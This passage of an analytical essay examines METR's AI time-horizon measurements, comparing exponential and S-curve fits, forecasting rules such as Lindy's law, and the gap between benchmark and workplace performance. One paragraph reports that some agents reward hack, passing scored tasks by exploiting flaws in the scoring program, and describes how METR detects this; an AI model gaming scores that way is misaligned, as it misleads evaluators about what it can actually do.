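Human completion times are least reliable for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the full suite use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

An error in the human times affects the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people.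 METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and allowing for these raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is wrong if the error grows with the length of the task. For example, if a tenfold rise in recorded length were really fivefold, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become just over five months. ErnestScribbler suggests one such bias, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which outsiders cannot test without more data. Those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend.

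The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. METR says that it followed no rigid rule in selecting the new tasks for version 1.1, and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change in tasks shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The software that runs the agents had a smaller effect, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with METR's old system than with its new one.

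METR's curve also assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's time horizon across most of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth in those years required little gain in ability. This does not explain the fast growth of 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

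Some agents cheat through reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for hacks, and several people review suspicious runs before it settles the scores. For version 1.1, it also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to hack. Any cheating that reviewers miss makes the estimated horizon too long, and one mistake can have a large effect because there are so few long tasks.

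The same shortage of long tasks explains the wide intervals for recent models. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so the data put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. Joel Becker of METR said in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Scores on a normal benchmark flatten when models solve nearly all of its tasks, but time horizon estimates become imprecise, so a real slowdown among the strongest models could have gone unnoticed in early 2026.

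Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. The hardest tasks in version 1.1 take people about 30 hours. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do it. Newsroom America says the tasks added in November are "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones, so the 27-hour figure probably also depends on estimated rather than measured times.

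Cotra, who works at METR, questions whether the measure still makes sense for tasks that take weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but people normally divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a team of people would need.

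### Horizons on other kinds of task

METR has also estimated horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differ in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a domain has a horizon 100 times shorter than software but the same doubling time, it is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost four years if they double every seven months. The delay would be longer in any domain where progress is slower, and models did worse on the judgement tasks in the November update.

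Even within software, the horizon depends on whose completion times METR uses. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. An agent with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore have a horizon of only half an hour to two hours based on maintainers' times, so METR compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

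Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects. The trend from late 2023 through 2024 was again exponential, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Part of the difference may come from SWE-bench Verified's human times, which are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. These estimates may be especially low for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the gap in human time between easy and hard tasks and make growth look faster.

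### Why horizons might grow exponentially

Ord offers a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task has n steps, and at each step the agent has the same small probability ε of making a mistake that ruins the result. It completes the task with probability

(1 − ε)^n ≈ e^(−εn)

Setting this to 50% gives a horizon of n = ln 2/ε, or about 0.69/ε steps. The horizon is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 139 at 0.5%, and 277 at 0.25%, so it doubles each time the error rate halves. Sinha and colleagues made the same argument in 2025.

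This is one reason scores on short tasks can look flat while horizons grow quickly. In the example, single-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. The horizon doubles each time, even though the gains in accuracy get smaller.

Only mistakes that the agent fails to repair count towards ε, so agents can also lengthen their horizons by recovering from more of their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 runs, while the later reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32.

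The model fits METR's data only roughly. If ε is the same for every task, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR figures of about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 2.75, which is close. But the ratio was usually four to six in the original paper, and it was about 11 for Opus 4.5. The table compares the constant-error model with METR's curve for an agent whose 50% horizon is five times as long as its 80% horizon.

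| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success with a constant error rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% |

On METR's curve, agents fail more often on short tasks than the simple model predicts and succeed far more often on very long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's example, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task of that length, it would succeed in six out of six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

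Errors within a run may not be independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that answered without reasoning first made more errors after earlier ones. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

Even if error rates differ between tasks, halving all of them still doubles the horizon, because the agent then does as well on tasks twice as long as before. If error rates fall only on some kinds of task, such as those that suit reinforcement learning, the effect on the horizon depends on how many of those tasks the suite contains.

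The model relates the horizon to the error rate, but it doesn't explain why the error rate should keep halving at regular intervals, as exponential growth in horizons requires. If the error rate instead fell by a fixed amount each year, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially and approach infinity as the error rate approached zero. If the error rate fell towards a minimum above zero, the horizon would level off. With a minimum of 0.1% per step, the horizon could never exceed about 693 steps.

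## Statistical tests: whether the data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

Suppose the time horizon stands at 27 hours, METR's figure for the best public models in November 2026, and doubles every 3.6 months. The table compares that exponential with two logistic curves that have the same rate parameter k but level off at 1,000 and 100 hours.

| Months from now | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
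|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 6 | 86 | 81 | 54 |
| 12 | 272 | 219 | 79 |
| 18 | 864 | 470 | 92 |
| 24 | 2,743 | 738 | 97 |

If the ceiling were 100 hours, the slowdown would be visible fairly soon. At a horizon of 27 hours, the growth rate would already be down to 73% of k, so the horizon would double every 4.9 months instead of every 3.6. A year later, the horizon would be less than a third of what the exponential predicts.

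A ceiling of 1,000 hours is much harder to detect. It puts the horizon only 6% below the exponential after six months, and about a fifth below after a year. Measurement error is larger than that, since METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 to 8 hours. A small error in the doubling time would also hide the difference, because an exponential that doubles every four months reaches 216 hours after a year, almost the same as the logistic curve. The gap becomes obvious only after about 18 months, when the horizon is close to the inflection point at 500 hours. Past data don't help either, because the two curves were almost equal a year ago.

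### Why early data say little about a ceiling

A logistic curve has three unknowns: the initial growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point. Three perfect measurements would determine all of them, but real measurements contain errors. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that these errors matter so much because data from far below the ceiling contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. After the inflection point, the data determine the ceiling well but not the initial growth rate.

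In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated points from a known S-curve with some error and refitted the curve as more points came in. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle part, with more than 40 points available. They became right only once the data started to level off.

Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with only five points, all from before the inflection point of a logistic curve whose ceiling was 1. The random errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the true value of each of the first three points. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the method was given the growth rate. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because it assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the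 midpoint of that range is the true ceiling. Nobody knows enough about the ceiling for AI to set such a range.

Early fits also tend to err by putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. These errors go together because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In a simulated epidemic that Sandberg and colleagues studied, the estimated inflection date kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection point arrived.

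All this assumes that the curve is logistic, and there may be no good reason to think so. In a logistic curve, the growth rate starts falling at once, in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Other S-curves slow down later. In one of the paper's examples, the growth rate is

k × min(1, 2 − 2A/K)

The growth rate stays at k until A reaches half the ceiling K, then begins to fall. If time horizons followed this formula with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, they would keep doubling every 3.6 months for another 15 months. Even perfect measurements during those months could not distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 hours from one of 10,000.

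Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates this in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* with five curves that start out almost identically. Four level off, at heights that differ by up to a factor of four, and the fifth never does. Armstrong concludes that a forecaster has to work out what will cause the slowdown. In an epidemic, the number of people infected cannot exceed the population. If each infected person initially infects R₀ others and people mix at random, infections stop growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, which is two-thirds when R₀ is 3. A forecaster can therefore estimate the ceiling from the way the disease spreads, long before growth in cases slows. Time horizons have no known equivalent of the population size.

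### A fit with its inflection point in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They fit a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025. If that is right, absolute gains in time horizon began to shrink after that date.

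Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation. They suppose that a model's horizon h is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is base capability, which comes mainly from larger models and better data, and r is reasoning capability, which counts only for reasoning models. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, two months after the release of the first reasoning model, and reasoning capability would pass its own in June 2026. If the model is right, gains from reasoning have masked the slowdown in base capability, and growth will flatten unless another breakthrough follows.

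The paper measures how closely each curve matches the horizons of the same 15 models. The typical error in the table is the square root of the paper's mean squared error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
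| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The comparison favours the logistic curve, which seems to win easily. Ge and colleagues chose the curve's parameters to minimise the squared error in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. The difference is large because horizons range from seconds to hours. With the later estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, a 10% error adds 0.12 to the sum of squares for GPT-4 and 467 for GPT-5. The newest models therefore determine almost the whole logistic fit, and the curve could be wrong by a factor of 30 about GPT-2 with almost no effect on the sum.

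The last row of the table also shows that these errors are weak evidence of which shape is right. When the reasoning term has no weight, the model with two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so its best possible error cannot be larger than METR's, yet its actual error is more than eight times as large. The fitting method must be the reason, since Ge and colleagues fitted all three two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then judged them by horizons in minutes.

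Every error in the table is also in-sample, meaning it measures how well a curve describes the data used to fit it. Adding parameters nearly always reduces this error. The two-part model with S-curves has six curve parameters, while the exponential has two, and at most seven of the 15 models provide any information about reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call their comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and present the paper as a competing hypothesis rather than a forecast.

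According to the paper, METR dismissed logistic curves because their fitted inflection points were far in the future. On its website, METR gives a different reason. Small changes in the data can wildly change the ceiling of a logistic curve fitted only to its left side. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is too strong, since a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits such data just as well as an exponential. The better objection is that the fitted ceiling is unreliable.

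### How the projections compare with later models

METR has since measured several stronger models, so the projections can now be tested. The single logistic curve reached half its ceiling in June 2025, two months before the release of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. Because the curve fits the data closely, its ceiling cannot be much above five hours.

METR had already added an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's data did not include it. The next estimates, about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, were far above the ceiling. Some of the increase comes from the new task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about eight hours, still below the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours.

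The two-part model did somewhat better, but its projection was also too low. Ge and colleagues projected that the time horizon would stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of one hour in February 2025 grows to only about five hours by that date. Reasoning capability would then be near the middle of its S-curve, so it could at most about double. Base capability had already mostly levelled off, according to the paper. Together these put the ceiling on the overall horizon at roughly 10 hours, but the best public models had reached 27 hours by November.

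METR's long-run exponential failed the same test, since it also predicted about five hours for July. A faster exponential, estimated only from recent releases, fits the later models. People who believe in exponential growth have therefore had to shorten their doubling time, just as someone fitting an S-curve would now have to move the inflection point. The new data are strong evidence against a ceiling of 5 or 10 hours, but they don't establish that growth is exponential.

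Ge and colleagues later turned the paper into a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They changed the title from a question to a claim, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). The abstract repeats the earlier claims and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The later measurements went above both of the paper's curves, which would have justified a more cautious title than the original.

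### Stacked S-curves

The failure of these particular projections leaves the paper's broader idea standing. Overall progress could be a stack of S-curves, like the airspeed record with its successive types of engine. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the simplest version, a product of k identical S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

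Here x is time, σ is the logistic function and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Each factor grows exponentially at a rate of 1 long before its inflection point, so the product at first grows at a rate of k. Each factor that levels off reduces the total rate by 1. Once the last factor has levelled off, the product is nearly flat.

The paper describes growth as exponential until the final inflection point, but with a rate that falls along the way. With four technologies, the growth rate would fall from 4 to about 3, 2, 1 and finally zero, so the doubling time would rise by a third, then by half, and then double. In a short and noisy record, this might look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR's record bends the opposite way, however, because doubling times are shorter for newer models.

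A stack of S-curves can speed up if a later technology rises more steeply than the earlier ones or adds something new. The two-part model allows for this because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears. But because a stack can speed up, slow down or hold steady depending on when new technologies arrive, it fits almost any record. It yields a prediction only when combined with a claim about what comes next.

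New technologies would have to join the stack quickly to sustain the present pace of about tenfold a year. One that could raise horizons tenfold in total would sustain that pace for only one year. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, does make such a prediction. It forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. The reasoning is probably that a developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% increases its reinforcement learning fiftyfold, on top of any growth in its total budget, but moving the other half of the budget could then only double it. Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, though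 the forecast also covers 2027. A new source of growth could also offset the slowdown. METR attributes most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic to AI's own contribution to research, which neither of Ge and colleagues' curves includes.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A better way to compare curves is to see how well they predict data that played no part in fitting them. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability:

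- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index built from several sets of problems, including FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure and t is time. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in y means exponential growth in hours.

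| Curve | Formula for y | Meaning for horizons in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two exponentials with different doubling times |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Exponential whose doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shrinks slowly |
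| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the early models alone, usually at least four or five data points, and measured the error in its predictions for later models. It then repeated this with one more data point each time until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the six months after each fit. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested the stability of the curves' ranking by removing individual observations or blocks of them. The overall conclusions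 were the same for all four versions of the data.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Across those three, the reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning models and other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several continuously accelerating curves, including the hyperbola, also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts because the hyperbola keeps accelerating, whereas the reasoning split has only one lasting change of pace.

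WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line described its data best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at restricted conditions like WeirdML's. By contrast, the three measures that accelerated consist largely of verifiable programming and mathematics tasks. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change of pace, so the result is only a weak reason to doubt that the speed-up is general.

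Epoch AI's test is much stronger evidence than the in-sample errors in Ge and colleagues' paper, but it could not have shown an S-curve because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Five can only speed up and the single line cannot bend, so only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have fit a slowdown. A marked slowdown before the spring of 2026 would probably have shown up in these two fits, but it appeared in neither. The six-month scoring period is also too short to reveal a distant limit. In the example at the start, a ceiling of 1,000 hours changes the six-month forecast by only 6%.

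Both studies treat reasoning models as the main reason for the fast growth since 2024, but they differ on how long the effect lasts. The reasoning split extends the faster line indefinitely, while Ge and colleagues assume that reasoning follows its own S-curve. Data from the steep part of that curve would look much the same under either assumption.

### Earlier predictions of levelling off

Forecasters in other fields have often announced a turning point too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues recount that a steady stream of papers has since predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite. Curves of the type Hubbert used have often described production in individual regions well, but the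 worldwide limit was hard to know beforehand.

Epidemic forecasts have made similar errors over much shorter periods. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote about it in 2021, the number of infections was at least ten times as high. Logistic curves had fit the early outbreaks in China well, but only in retrospect. The models also left out second and third waves, which add new S-curves to the total just as new technologies do.

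The essayist Scott Alexander adds two more cases in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would decline more slowly, but they mostly kept falling at the same pace. Energy forecasters wrongly predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues' paper first among these failures because the next model METR measured after the analysis landed far from the projected curve.

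Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed. They show that people can wrongly predict levelling off for decades, but not how often such forecasts are wrong. To measure that, someone would need to collect predictions before knowing the results, including predictions that a trend would continue. The statistical explanation from Sandberg and colleagues is more persuasive than the list because it gives a reason to expect early fits to err in this direction.

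### Lindy's law

If a curve fit cannot show when a trend will end, a forecaster may want a default estimate. Alexander proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In Alexander's example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because it would be a great coincidence to arrive in the final hour of such a long interval. If the last eruption had been ten minutes ago, another within the hour would be quite likely.

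Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before the essay, and so expects another seven years. The essay also puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%. The figure comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a trend of age a ends within the next s years is

s / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, this gives 2/9, or 22%. The figure is 42% for the next five years and 50% for the next seven, so the median remaining time is seven years. The average remaining time is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

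The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would lower the chance that the trend ends within two years to 18%. But the essay also says that the trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. Epoch AI's analysis puts such a change in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models. That makes the fast trend only about two years old and raises the chance to 50%. A trend can also end by giving way to faster growth, as happened in 2024, so none of these figures is the probability of levelling off.

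The geyser argument also assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment. The timing may not be random for people who ask how long AI progress will last, since they are asking because progress has become fast enough to attract attention. Sandberg and colleagues urge caution about a closely related rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and cite published criticism of it. They also point out that most observations of an S-curve are close to zero or close to the ceiling. This counts against early S-curve fits, which tend to put the present at the halfway level, where an observation is least likely to fall.

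The most important objection is that Lindy's law assumes the forecaster doesn't know the causes, as Alexander acknowledges. Someone who knows how a disease spreads should use that knowledge and ignore the age of the epidemic. AI forecasters have partial knowledge. They know roughly what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models keep getting better. Alexander argues that anyone who predicts that AI will level off before some dangerous point should either present a model of the causes or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default. That is reasonable, but anyone who predicts that the trend will reach that point should do the same. Two more years of doubling every 3.6 months would multiply horizons by about 100, and whether that is possible depends on how much compute, money and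 data developers can still add.

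## Observation of real work: whether longer benchmark horizons carry over

The curves discussed so far describe self-contained tests that a computer scores. At work, instructions are often vague, the code is large and old, and a colleague decides whether the result is good enough. The benchmark doubling times may not apply there, so benchmark horizons could keep growing exponentially while agents become useful much more slowly.

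In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how well agents do the tasks that the companies' own employees give them. Agents probably do better at AI companies than in most other workplaces, because much of the work is software and the staff know the agents well.

### What OpenAI and Google recorded

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI scored its coding agents on tasks that members of its research organisation had given them. An AI classifier went through the tasks, and OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would have taken and checked how each one had turned out. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

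In November, a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) extended the figures to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates below for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it. OpenAI's definition of a "research intern" includes human direction, which is how it could announce in September that it had built an automated one, able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

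Success also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, or running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

The success rates probably overstate how well agents do at research in general. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. Very little of the agents' output in the September report was high-level planning. The rates also exclude uncertain outcomes, which removes many tasks whose results are hard to check.

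METR's formula can convert the percentages into rough horizons. If each group's task length is set at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October rates give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is much less certain because it is far outside the range of task lengths used to calculate it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that AI is taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved. A comparison by the writer Ramez Naam implies that the 80% horizon inside Google was about nine minutes.

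### How large the gap is

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' 80% horizons with what benchmarks and forecasts would suggest. The benchmark horizons are also estimates, which Naam made by converting ECI scores to time horizons.

| Horizon used for comparison | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same model, from its ECI score | 33 | 41 |
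| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the leading models on 1 September, 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes calculated above, and about 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark estimates for the same models must then be between six and seven hours.

The last row of the table exaggerates the gap. METR measured a 27-hour horizon in November, but at 50% success. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put the 80% horizon of the leading public models at roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's estimates for the same models fall within that range, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

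Differences in date matter less, because one month changes a horizon by only about a fifth at the benchmark's pace. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Argon card to 13 October, and OpenAI's latest rates are also for October.

The choice of success rate has a larger effect on the gap. At a 50% success rate, METR's 27-hour horizon is about 12 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI, while Naam's figure at 80% is 33 times. In OpenAI's data, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

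Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the essay. An employee may ask for a fix that cannot work, or for a result that needs access the agent doesn't have. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible and the agent's curve on the rest has β = 1. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. The impossible tasks therefore divide its measured 80% horizon by four, but its 50% horizon by only 1.4. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But for most of METR's tasks, at least one person has succeeded.

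The hours may also refer to different kinds of worker. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who already know the code. If the same factor applied at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours, and the gap at 50% could vanish. At 80%, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. OpenAI's human times are also estimates, so they could be wrong by a constant factor, as METR's could.

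The comparison is therefore good evidence that METR's horizon does not measure the length of job that an employee can delegate without supervision. It is much weaker evidence that benchmarks overstate ability by a factor of 33, because differences in the human times and impossible tasks could account for most of that. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

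### Messy tasks and human reviewers

METR had found signs of such a gap before the companies published their data. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that clean tests lack, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on both, which suggests that messiness lowered performance without slowing its growth. The messier tasks were still automatically scored tests, so this result is weak evidence about the messiest work.

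A second problem with automatic scoring is that code can pass every test and still be unusable. In a later study, METR found that agents' measured performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that, for the open-source problems in SWE-bench, maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests, because of poor code quality or violations of the project's conventions.

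If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes whatever the length of the task, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time. But the rejection rate is unlikely to be a fixed property of AI, because developers can train agents to write cleaner code, and maintainers sometimes reject people's work too.

The gap between performance on tests and in real work may be hard to remove from any automatically scored benchmark. METR (2026) points out in a January note on the limits of time horizons that developers can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning. Models therefore get extensive practice on such tasks. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would need to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies train on, which is difficult for a small organisation. This is also a reason to expect the gap to grow, because companies will keep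 adding training tasks like those in benchmarks.

### Tasks that need judgement

Besides writing code to a specification, research requires deciding which questions are worth asking and judging whether an argument is good. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tests of both kinds of judgment.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a similar test in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, with a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

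AI models are getting better at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR placed the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". No design has yet been useful to METR, so the bar was evidently lower than usefulness. This is real progress within a year, but the scale has no units, so it gives no doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

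In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it showed the same weakness on a longer, open-ended research task, where it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

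Claude Mythos 5.2 improved most clearly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR (2026) called it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on these tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit that summary before METR approved it. The judgement rested partly on information from Anthropic, though METR's own test results also supported it.

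Although there are few of these tests, they matter for self-directed improvement because a system that programs well but chooses poor experiments would still need people to direct it. But the tests cover only a few kinds of judgement. Scoring philosophical arguments is very different from choosing a training method, where a small experiment can often show whether the choice was right.

### Whether the gap is growing

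If work horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor, both grow at the same rate. For example, if work horizons were always 33 times shorter and benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon at work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark.

If the gap widens, growth at work is slower. When benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and work horizons every T months, a gap that starts at G becomes, after t months,

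G × 2^(t/3.6 − t/T)

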